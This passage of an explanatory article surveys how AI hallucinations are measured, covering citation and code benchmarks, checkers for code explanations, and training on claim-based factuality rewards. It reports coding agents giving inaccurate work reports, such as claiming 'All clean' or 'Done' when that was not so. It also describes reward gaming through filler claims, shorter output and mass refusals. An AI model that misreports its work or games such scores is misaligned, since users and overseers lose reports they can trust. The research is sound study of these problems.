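One cause is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the judge could read documents that a model had cited without reading. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in unsupported content. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to read and summarise. A training reward based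 on this score could push a model towards citing such pages, even when a specialist would prefer the original study.

Search helped less with law. Opus's failure rate on legal cases fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

All the tested models came out between August and December 2025. In May 2026, the benchmark's website still listed Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search as the strongest, with hallucination rates of about 30%, though GPT-5.2's average in the full results is 38.2%. Newer models may well do better, so these rates are a poor guide to current performance.

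### How far to trust the judge

Two people extracted and checked every claim in ten research answers by hand to see how well the automated version worked. They needed ten hours for about 120 claims.

The program extracted 128 claims, including all 120 that both people had found. Of the other eight, seven were valid claims that at least one person had missed, and one was a mistake. This task is easier than extracting claims from free prose, because a citation marks where each claim is.

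The judge agreed with the annotators on about 88% of verdicts. For legal cases, a person reviewed 100 of its decisions and agreed with 94% on whether the source existed and 86% on whether it supported the claim. The legal figures may be a little high because the reviewer was asked whether the judge's decision was right instead of deciding independently.

Many disagreements between the judge and the human annotators were about how strict to be. The judge rejected a reference to a physics-education paper because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 and the record listed 637–645. It also rejected a claim that cited Carol Dweck's book on how people respond to difficulty. The answer had summarised the book's advice correctly but added sample questions for a physics class, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", that aren't in the book. The human annotators accepted these questions as an application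 of the book's ideas.

The judge could also be too lenient. It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks based on a case about the name "Fish-Fri". The reviewer objected that the court had never stated such a rule and that the answer had generalised from one decision. The two human annotators on the research questions disagreed over similar cases, so a better judge wouldn't settle all of them. Roughly one verdict in eight is open to dispute, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

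Strictness also helps explain why the rates are so high. GPT-5 Thinking failed on 87.3% of HalluHard's research claims without search. In OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the same model's rate is 3.7% on FActScore's biographies and between 1% and 1.5% on LongFact, the questions released with SAFE. HalluHard's questions are harder, but its definition of hallucination is also stricter. It counts a true statement about physics teaching as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't contain it or if the page numbers are wrong.

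Failure rates rose over the three turns in every subject that required citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166, while Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. That seems too few to explain much of the rise for Opus, and follow-up questions may require more obscure details. Each repetition can also count as a new failure, since the benchmark doesn't discount errors carried over from earlier answers.

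### Why a function call can't be checked alone

For code, Fan and colleagues gave up on separate claims. Suppose an answer defines a function called `load_trials` near the top and uses it 30 lines later:

`trials = load_trials("results.csv")`

An extractor could turn this line into the claim "`load_trials` reads a results file". A verifier would search for the function, find no library that contains it, and report that it doesn't exist, even though the model defined it in its own code. Nearly every program of any length defines its own functions, so checking calls one by one would produce many false alarms.

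The same problem affects calls to real libraries. Whether `table.filter(...)` is right depends on which library `table` comes from, and the line that shows this may be at the top of the file. In Polars, a Python library for working with tables, `filter` keeps the rows that meet a condition. In pandas, an older library for the same purpose, it selects rows or columns by name.

An extractor can make a biographical claim like "She was a botanist" self-contained by replacing the pronoun with a name. To do the same for a function call, it may have to add the import, the line that created the object, and the definitions of any functions involved, until the claim contains most of the program.

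HalluHard therefore gives the judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, the entire answer and has it look for three kinds of error:

- an installation instruction that is wrong
- an import of a package or module that doesn't exist
- a call to a function or parameter that doesn't exist, or a false statement about what a function does

A single error of any kind marks the whole answer as a hallucination. The judge stops checking a category once it finds an error, so the result doesn't show how many errors the answer has. The judge only reads the code. FacTool also treats a program as one claim, but it runs the program on test inputs.

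Each model wrote 600 coding answers, 150 in each of four programming languages. Here are the shares that the judge flagged:

| Model | Elixir | Python | R | Scala | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 35.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 18.0% | 11.3% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 32.0% | 22.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
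| DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking | 82.7% | 48.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 67.8% |

Search halved GPT-5.2's rate. Opus did slightly worse with search, although the difference of about 20 answers in 600 could be chance. Most models did best in Python, the most widely used of the four languages.

Wrong function calls were more common than wrong imports or installations. Fan and colleagues connect this with the citation results, where models got the source right more often than its content. In their view, both happen because titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or function appear mostly in the paper or documentation itself.

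### Rates per claim and per answer

Opus with search has a rate of 29.6% on research questions and 29.0% on code, but the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of whole answers.

As with FacTool's verdicts on factual answers, small error rates per item add up over a whole answer. If a program has ten library calls, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. A 29% error rate for whole answers could therefore reflect a fairly low error rate per call. By the same calculation, if an answer makes five research claims and each has a 29.6% chance of failing, 83% of such answers would contain at least one failure. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but probably still far above 29%.

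HalluHard's headline figure of 30.2% for Opus with search is the plain average of three per-claim rates and one per-answer rate. It can be used to roughly rank models tested in the same way, but it isn't a percentage of either claims or answers. We also can't tell from these numbers whether Opus is more reliable on research or on code, because research is scored per claim and code per answer.

Counting whole answers also favours short programs. Failure rates on code fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower requests, such as "fix this function" after "build X". Narrower requests presumably lead to shorter answers with fewer calls, so the rate per answer could fall even if the model made as many mistakes per call. If the rate were used as a reward, a model could lower it by writing less code, or by writing its own simple functions instead of calling unfamiliar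 libraries.

### A program that passes and is wrong

Suppose a clinic asks for a program that finds each patient's most recent blood-pressure reading. A model tells the user to run `pip install pandas` and writes this:

```
import pandas as pd

def latest_readings(path):
    readings = pd.read_csv(path)
    readings = readings.sort_values("date", ascending=False)
    return readings.drop_duplicates("patient", keep="last")
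```

The installation command is correct, and the package exists. All three library functions also exist and accept the parameters used here. The program passes every part of HalluHard's check.

The program also returns the wrong readings. The fifth line sorts the table from newest to oldest, and the last line keeps the final row for each patient, which is the oldest. A patient whose reading was 150 in January and 128 in March would appear with 150. The program runs without an error and returns one row per patient, so the output looks right. Changing `keep="last"` to `keep="first"` would fix it.

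Running the function on a table with a known answer would expose the bug. A careful reader might also notice it, and GPT-5-mini might well detect it, but the instructions don't require this check. Yet an answer with correct logic fails if it gives the wrong installation command for a package the user already has.

### Leaving reasoning errors out

The sorting mistake is an error of reasoning, and HalluHard excludes those on purpose. It counts as hallucinations only factual mistakes that lack grounding.

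There is a good case for this. Anyone can check a verdict about a source by opening the source, but a verdict about reasoning often depends on the judge's own ability to solve the problem. The errors also need different fixes. Search access removed most of the invented references but wouldn't have corrected the sort order, so a developer who saw only a combined rate wouldn't know which problem to work on.

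Prose answers, though, sometimes need to be checked whole too. A medical answer might cite one trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure and another study linking lower blood pressure to fewer strokes, then conclude that the drug prevents strokes. Both cited statements are accurate, but the conclusion may be false, since a drug can improve a measurement without preventing the disease.

If the conclusion has no citation, the extractor skips it and the answer gets full marks. If the model cites the first trial for it, the claim fails, because the trial didn't measure strokes. So the score either ignores the inference or counts it as a hallucination, depending on where the model puts its citations. The same happens to sound inferences, as the judge's verdict on the Dweck claim shows. A model trained on this score could learn to leave citations off its conclusions, which would make them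 harder for readers to check.

The amount that goes unmeasured depends on the subject, and it may be large in medicine. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025) defines hallucination more broadly, including logically inconsistent output if it could change a clinical decision. The study tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to gaps in knowledge. Some of the tasks tested medical reasoning, which probably raised that share.

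The definition may also affect which remedies seem to work. Breazeal found that prompting models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of comparisons. On HalluHard, thinking before answering lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8% but barely changed DeepSeek's (75.8% without it, 76.8% with it). The models and tasks differ, so other explanations are possible. But a model can use extra reasoning to catch a contradiction in its answer much more easily than to work out the contents of a paper it hasn't read.

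## Explanations of code: checking names and checking behaviour

HalluHard judges each coding answer as a whole, but models also write a lot of prose about code, such as comments, function summaries and reports of what they have changed. This prose can be split into claims much as a biography can, and the verifier can check them against the program itself, so it doesn't need a search engine.

### Tracing names back to the code

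The closest carry-over of the biography method is the Entity Tracing Framework, which Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, built for summaries of Java code. It works in four steps:

1. A parser, a program that breaks code into its parts, lists the names in the code, including variables, functions and classes.
2. A language model lists the names that the summary mentions.
3. A program matches the two lists. If a name is missing from the code, every sentence that contains it counts as a hallucination.
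4. For each name that matches, a language model reads the sentences that mention it and judges whether they describe it correctly.

The last step is needed because a summary can use real names and still be wrong. One Java method, `getJobID`, takes a job's name and always returns −1. A model wrote that the method connects to a database and looks up the job's ID, which is a reasonable guess from the name, but the code does neither.

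To test the framework, Maharaj and colleagues had seven models summarise real Java functions, and did not add any errors to the summaries themselves. Experts labelled 411 of the summaries, which gave 9,933 samples, each consisting of a name and the sentences about it. Only 3% of the samples were incorrect, and in another 6% the sentences were irrelevant to the name. But an average summary contained 24 samples, so 32% of summaries had at least one error.

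The team sorted the errors by cause. Complex code, such as nested conditions, caused 52%. Missing knowledge, for example of a library, was the next most common cause. Guessing from a name, as with `getJobID`, caused 13%, and most of the rest came from misleading comments.

The reported macro-F1 of 73% is for deciding whether a whole summary contains a hallucination, with GPT-4o as the language model. Asking GPT-4o directly scored 28%, a very weak baseline, since a checker that approved every summary would score 41% by the published label counts. For individual names, GPT-4o scored 61%, compared with 49% for approving every name.

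The framework can miss a name if the summary writes it in a different form, such as "prepared statement" for the class `PreparedStatement`. It also never checks a sentence that contains no names from the code.

### ReFEree's four kinds of error

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, check every sentence, whether or not it contains a name. Their system doesn't split sentences any further. Instead, a language model judges each one four times, looking for a different kind of error each time:

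| Kind of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 14% | The summary mentions `should_exclude`, but the function is called `should_remove` |
| Wrong type | 15% | The summary says a function returns text, but it returns a module |
| Wrong behaviour | 35% | The summary says a function flattens nested dictionaries, but it only joins the top level |
| Irrelevant content | 33% | The summary explains what the UTC time standard is |

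The shares come from 300 summaries by three models, in which annotators found 384 errors. The remaining 3% were mostly repetition.

The score is the share of judgements that find no error. A four-sentence summary gets 16 judgements, so if its only error is one sentence that describes the behaviour wrongly, it scores 15/16, or 0.94. That score is too high if the wrong sentence states what the function does.

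In a real project, the evidence is often in another file. The `should_exclude` error, for example, is visible only in the definition of a helper function. ReFEree therefore parses every file in the project and builds a graph that links names to their definitions. When it checks a summary, it gives the judge the code along with the definition of each name the function uses directly, or the documentation if the name comes from an outside library.

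Bae and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 1,825 Python summaries and 230 Java summaries. Each figure below averages three correlation measures, and all the methods used GPT-4.1-mini. G-Eval has a language model give the whole summary a single rating.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, adapted to code | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with the fetched definitions | 0.418 | 0.463 |
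| ReFEree without the definitions | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Splitting summaries into atomic claims did no better than giving each summary a single overall rating. The paper reports that ReFEree improves on G-Eval by 15% to 18%, but some of that gain comes from the extra context ReFEree is given. When both methods are given the definitions, ReFEree's lead in Java shrinks to 0.017.

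The test also favours ReFEree. Because natural summaries contained too few errors of some kinds, Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT write summaries with deliberate errors, using a prompt that described the same four kinds ReFEree checks for. The correlation was only 0.30 on 183 descriptions written by developers, but people had rated nearly all of these as accurate, so there was little variation to measure.

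The labels aren't always right either. One example of "wrong behaviour" is a summary saying that the code uses Python's `inspect` module to retrieve a function's argument specification. The summary is correct, but the annotators objected that the library call, `getfullargspec`, returns the arguments' values. Running the call would have shown that it returns the parameters' names and defaults.

"Irrelevant content" is the most awkward category because it covers invented uses, true background information and statements of purpose. In one example, the annotators marked as irrelevant a sentence saying that a function for converting web addresses is useful in web crawlers. A model trained on this score could learn to leave out what a function is for, which is often what a reader most wants to know.

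### Four sentences about one function

Here is an invented function that looks for a repeated item in a list:

```
def first_repeat(items):
    seen = []
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return item
        seen.append(item)
    return None
```

Suppose a model explains it in four sentences:

| Sentence | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "`first_repeat` takes `items` and creates a list called `seen`." | Read the names | True |
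| "For `[3, 5, 5, 3]` it returns 5." | Run the code | True |
| "It runs in linear time, because it goes through the list only once." | Reason about all inputs | False |
| "A simple loop is a better choice here than sorting the list first." | Judge the design | Depends on the purpose |

"Linear time" means that the running time grows in proportion to the length of the list. The function has only one visible loop, so the claim looks right. But `item in seen` searches the list of earlier items each time. If all n items are different, this takes

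0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items and 1,999,000 for 2,000. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

Timing the function on long lists without repeats would expose the problem. But if a list starts with 7, 7, the function stops at the second item however long the list is, so a badly chosen test would make the function seem fast. Even if the claim were true, no number of timings could prove it for every list.

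"The function is thread-safe" would be harder still to check. It means that the function works correctly when several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, call it at once. Each call creates its own `seen`, so calls can't interfere with each other there, but another thread could change `items` during the loop. Whether the claim is true depends on whether it is meant to cover that case, and a test could run thousands of times without the change happening at a moment that causes an error. Reading the code systematically is more reliable. For instance, a 2007 tool called iComment automatically analysed code to check comments about locks, which stop threads from using the same data at once.

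The sentence about design can't be judged true or false, but it may rest on a checkable fact. Sorting `[3, 5, 5, 3]` gives `[3, 3, 5, 5]`, which changes the first repeat from 5 to 3. If the model gives this as its reason, a verifier can check it by running both versions.

By its stated rules, the Entity Tracing Framework would check the sentence about `seen` but skip the sentences about speed and design because they contain no names from the code. It might reject the true sentence about `[3, 5, 5, 3]`, because it treats values as names to match and those numbers don't appear in the function. ReFEree would evaluate all four sentences. It would catch the false claim about speed only if its language model detected the hidden search, and it would probably mark the design sentence as irrelevant.

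### Turning sentences into tests

Explanations usually describe behaviour in general terms, such as "returns the first item that appears twice", so testing them requires choosing specific inputs. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The model rewrites a comment as statements of the form "when this happens, the method does that", then writes tests for each one. In one case, the comment said that a method returns null for an unknown column, but the test produced an error, which pinpointed the incorrect statement.

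About a fifth of the GPT-4 comments that Kang and colleagues examined contained an inaccuracy, but tests can't detect all of these errors. According to one comment, a setting accepts any of the listed compression methods, but the developers supported only some of them. Nothing in the method or its class showed this restriction. The researchers call this an error about intent, and checking for it requires asking the developers or reading their documentation.

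A generated test can also be wrong, so *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard. It generates tests from a method's documentation and runs them on the real code. If any fail, a language model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone. CASCADE reports a problem only if the new version passes at least one test that the real code failed and fails none that the real code passed. The paper's running example is a Java method, `startsWithAny`, whose documentation wrongly said that it ignores case.

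On 71 methods with wrong documentation and the same 71 after correction, CASCADE found 15 of the errors and raised two false alarms. Reporting every failed test would have found 41 errors but raised 27 false alarms. Even with the safeguard, precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39 when correct documentation was nine times as common as wrong documentation, a ratio closer to that in real projects. Passing every test also doesn't show that the documentation is correct, since FacTool passed the faulty vowel counter.

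These two studies used older models, but the task is still hard for newer ones. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, build checks from written specifications. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the 291 tasks and rejected correct code on 15% to 27%. No agent avoided both errors on more than 63% of the tasks. If used as a reward, checks like these would often penalise true explanations and miss false ones.

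### "The search returned 12 results"

When an agent reports that all tests pass or that a search returned 12 results, it is describing something that happened. The verifier can't confirm this from the finished code, so it needs a record of what the agent did.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records. The software that runs the agent's tools creates a digitally signed "receipt" for each call. The receipt lists the tool, the time, the number of results and selected facts from the output, along with fingerprints of the input and output. The model can't forge a receipt because it never has the signing key.

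After writing its answer, the model tags each claim with its basis, such as direct tool output or inference, and with the receipt that supports it. A program then compares the claim with the receipt. If the search receipt records 9 results, a claim of "12 results" fails. If there is no search receipt, the agent never ran the search. For an inference, the program checks only that the receipt contains the facts the inference starts from.

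Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. He left 600 of them correct and injected errors into the other 1,200, with 200 of each type:

| Injected error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| A wrong fact from the output | 89.1% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
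| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but each type was equally common and these six figures average 87%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers.

Like the planted errors in PERL, these are probably easier to catch than natural errors, which Basu acknowledges may be subtler. The system also doesn't check whether the tool's output was correct or whether the agent reasoned well from it. A receipt could show that a test command ran and that 12 tests passed, but "all tests pass" would still be misleading if the project had 40 tests.

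### Errors in real work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied naturally occurring errors in conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

Some errors were miscounts that a receipt might catch. One agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but it had added only 4, for a total of 10. In other cases, agents concluded more than their results supported. One ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line shows only that the check ran, and a later run found an error. Another agent reported "Done" after its code passed 225 tests, but it had pushed the changes to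 the wrong place.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13% misreported an observation, the category closest to most of Basu's injected errors. These shares may not hold for all reports, because users may notice overstated success more easily than a wrong count. But they suggest that a system tuned to catch mismatched numbers would miss many of the errors.

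A record may also be out of date. *AgentSWE* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had vouched for a program whose final file differed from every version it had run. A record of an earlier run would be genuine, but it wouldn't support the claim. The verifier has to check that the tested and delivered versions are the same.

Estimates of how common such errors are depend heavily on the method. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found serious mismatches in only 1.7% of 23,247 proposed code changes. But their score compares features such as the length of the description and the types of file it mentions, and doesn't check individual claims. In a validation sample, the score detected 55% of the mismatches that people had identified. Outright false reports of success may also be rare. In small tests, *Low-Cost Assays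 for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that most agents never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that extracts claims from a report and has GPT-6 Astra compare them with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The detector can be too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the detector rejected the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

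Using such a detector as a reward carries two risks, which Yang and colleagues point out but haven't tested. A model could learn wording that the detector misses, or it could report less. One agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had only the supporting code. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the finished work. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a reporting score on three accounts of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. A score that penalises only false claims would rate the last two equally.

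## Training on a claim-based reward: a reported success and an attempt to reproduce it

Most of the training risks described so far are predictions, because few of the teams that built these checkers trained a model with them. But in work from 2025, revised in July 2026, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward based on VeriScore's verdicts, and reported large gains. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce those gains and mostly couldn't, though they trained for far fewer steps.

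Chen and colleagues started from a comparison in which two models trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had rates of unsupported claims 10 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than similar models without that training. They suspected that reinforcement learning on maths and code had not targeted factual accuracy, so they set out to train for it directly.

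### Three terms and the tricks they target

The reward for an answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

where F is the number of supported claims (S in the earlier formulas), T is the number of all claims, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the last two terms count. A response that doesn't keep its reasoning and its answer in the required format gets −1.

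The first term penalizes false claims. It is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero but also lowers the scores of very short answers the most. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 1/2, while an answer with 50 true claims and no false ones scores 50/51, or 0.98.

The second term targets thin answers. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.

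The third term is there because a model can be accurate and detailed about the wrong thing. At the extreme, it could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article. A model came close to this in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was high in both precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

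The judge for this term is the original Llama model. It writes its own answer to the question and then picks the better of the two answers.

### The reported gains

The model first learned to imitate the most accurate of ten attempts at each of 3,000 questions, then trained with online reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions and includes an offline method for comparison. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

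| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then offline preference training | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The share of claims that were unsupported was 23.1 percentage points lower for the online version than for the original model, and the online version made 23% more supported claims. Offline training reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o rated its answers much lower.

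Results on the six sets varied a lot around the averages. On two of them, the number of supported claims barely changed. On Factory-Hard, the hardest, it rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and precision rose from 22% to 55%, but the win rate was only 47%, the lowest of the six. More than doubling the true content of an answer should make it better, so some of that content may not have been what the question asked for.

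Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both sides of the change. The original model's answer listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model's answer had no such made-up claims about staff, but it included a line about how the hospital's address makes it accessible to a large population.

Chen and colleagues also scored the results with VeriScore, the method that supplied the reward. They used different models to extract and verify claims in the final evaluation, which makes simple overfitting less likely. But nobody checked the answers by hand, which the team attributes to cost.

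### The best scores came with the worst answers

The most useful evidence in the paper is a comparison of the same training with different weights:

| λ (detail) | μ (judge) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
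| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main results come from the row with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, which switches off the detail term. That term was less necessary than had been argued. The number of supported claims rose even with precision as the only reward, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator already discourages short answers.

The row with λ = 0.01 and no judge has the highest precision and more supported claims than any other row except the last, but it also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone tracking only the claim scores would have picked this model as the best of the six.

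### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO. They first tried each in its original set-up and could not fully reproduce any of them.

A factuality score can be misleading even when a result seems to reproduce. With a method called KnowRL, the released model's accuracy on 500 short questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as published. But that accuracy excludes refusals, and the model now refused 93% of the questions, while its correct answers fell from nine to two.

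The team then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran the same tests. The table shows the results on biographies for the original model, Meta's method and a method called FAITH. In the last two columns, only supported claims that are relevant to the question earn credit.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
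| Original Llama | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FactGRPO (Meta) | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

Only two results were significantly better than the original model's. FAITH had higher relevant-only precision, but it had learned from short quiz answers and typically replied to a request for a biography with about three words. FactGRPO gained 0.017 in the last column, but this gain disappears if K, the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer, goes from 20 to 23.

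FactGRPO also did worse than the original model on short questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 42% to 23%. On SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 81% to 41%, and the share of its attempts that were right fell from 18% to 9%. The imitation stage alone produced nearly the same figures, so the reward didn't cause these changes.

### How much the failure to reproduce proves

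Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Meta's method on a small scale. They ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about 11% of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last. They conclude that the run shows the effect of a tenth of the training budget and isn't a test of the method itself. For the common benchmark, they used a single 8-billion-parameter model and trained each method once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

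The missing steps don't explain everything, though. In Meta's results, imitation raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5% before any reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues trained on the same 3,000 released examples, and precision went from 35.1% to 35.3%. The original model's score differs by nine points between the two papers, so differences in how they ran VeriScore may account for some of the discrepancy.

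Two other teams have trained models on a VeriScore reward, both as a baseline for their own methods. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports F1@K averaged over five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), training reduced the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%.

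The teams measured different things, which may explain why their results for Qwen3-8B appear to conflict. A model that drops its doubtful claims will gain precision, but F1@K also lowers the score when there are fewer supported claims. Differences in training data could also matter.

I think the reward does raise precision when training runs for long enough, at least on some models. The 23-point gain is much less certain. Luo and colleagues' result on the same Llama model is the best outside support for that figure, but it shows a much smaller gain, although on a different metric.

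### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claim" for a claim that is supported but irrelevant to the question. FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one in 36% of cases, and its reward rose with their number. In its first training run, which left out the judge's term by mistake, some answers drifted as far as the one about Leon Wildes:

| The question asked for a biography of | The answer was mostly about | First term of the reward |
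|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | What garden designers do | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his two names | 0.75 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

Restoring the judge's term would not have helped much, because it adds at most 0.1. A biography of the right Diego Suarez with a first term of 0.7 would score 0.8 with the judge's approval, still less than the 0.93 for general remarks about garden designers.

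The formula rewards filler most when evidence supports few of an answer's claims. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and evidence supports 7 of them, so the first term is 7/21, or 0.333. Deleting a false claim raises it to 7/20, or 0.350. Adding a true filler claim raises it to 8/22, or 0.364. Whenever fewer than half of the claims have support, adding a true claim on any topic raises the term more than removing a false one. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20, the same filler claim adds only 0.002.

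However, the 36% figure doesn't show that the reward caused the filler, because it is the lowest among the methods that answered at length, which ranged up to 46%. FactGRPO had 1.1 filler claims per biography, counted as all supported claims minus the relevant ones, against 1.4 for the original model. On the benchmark's more general questions, it had slightly more filler than the original (4.4 against 4.0). The model trained for only 400 steps, which may have been too few for it to learn to add filler. Meta's comparison of weights, where the win rate fell to 36.9%, is stronger evidence that training on claim scores produces filler.

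### Auditing the scorer

VeriScore supplied both the reward and the results, so its errors affect both. Two of the researchers behind the reproduction independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both thought that 24 weren't claims at all. VeriScore had counted song titles as supported claims, for instance, and had credited one answer for both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader".

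Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it underestimates precision. If those rates held for every claim, a measured precision of 0.34 would correspond to a true precision of about 0.56. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and left out those on which the annotators disagreed.

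In a reward, this kind of error is worse than random noise. A third of the rejected claims had supporting evidence, so training would discourage a model from making true statements that VeriScore fails to match with their evidence. It would also favor bland statements, which are easier to match.

The relevance labels had a similar bias. The language model that assigned them was correct for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed. The true share of biographies with filler is therefore probably below 36%.

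The claim lists also differ between repeat scoring runs for more than half of the answers. The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the original model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. With web evidence, the original model and the four methods that answered at length were within 0.07 of each other, so changing the evidence mattered more than changing the method.

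The ranking also changed with the source the verifier used. When the verifier checked claims against Wikipedia, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the original model, so whether Meta's method worked in this reproduction depends partly on the choice of source.

### Rewarding the absence of errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward that doesn't depend on counting claims. Their verifier checks the whole answer against a set of retrieved web passages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so adding true statements to an answer with an error leaves the reward at 0.

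The table compares this binary reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

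The binary reward did slightly better on long answers and avoided the large drop in quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the claims the model stopped making were mostly wrong ones.

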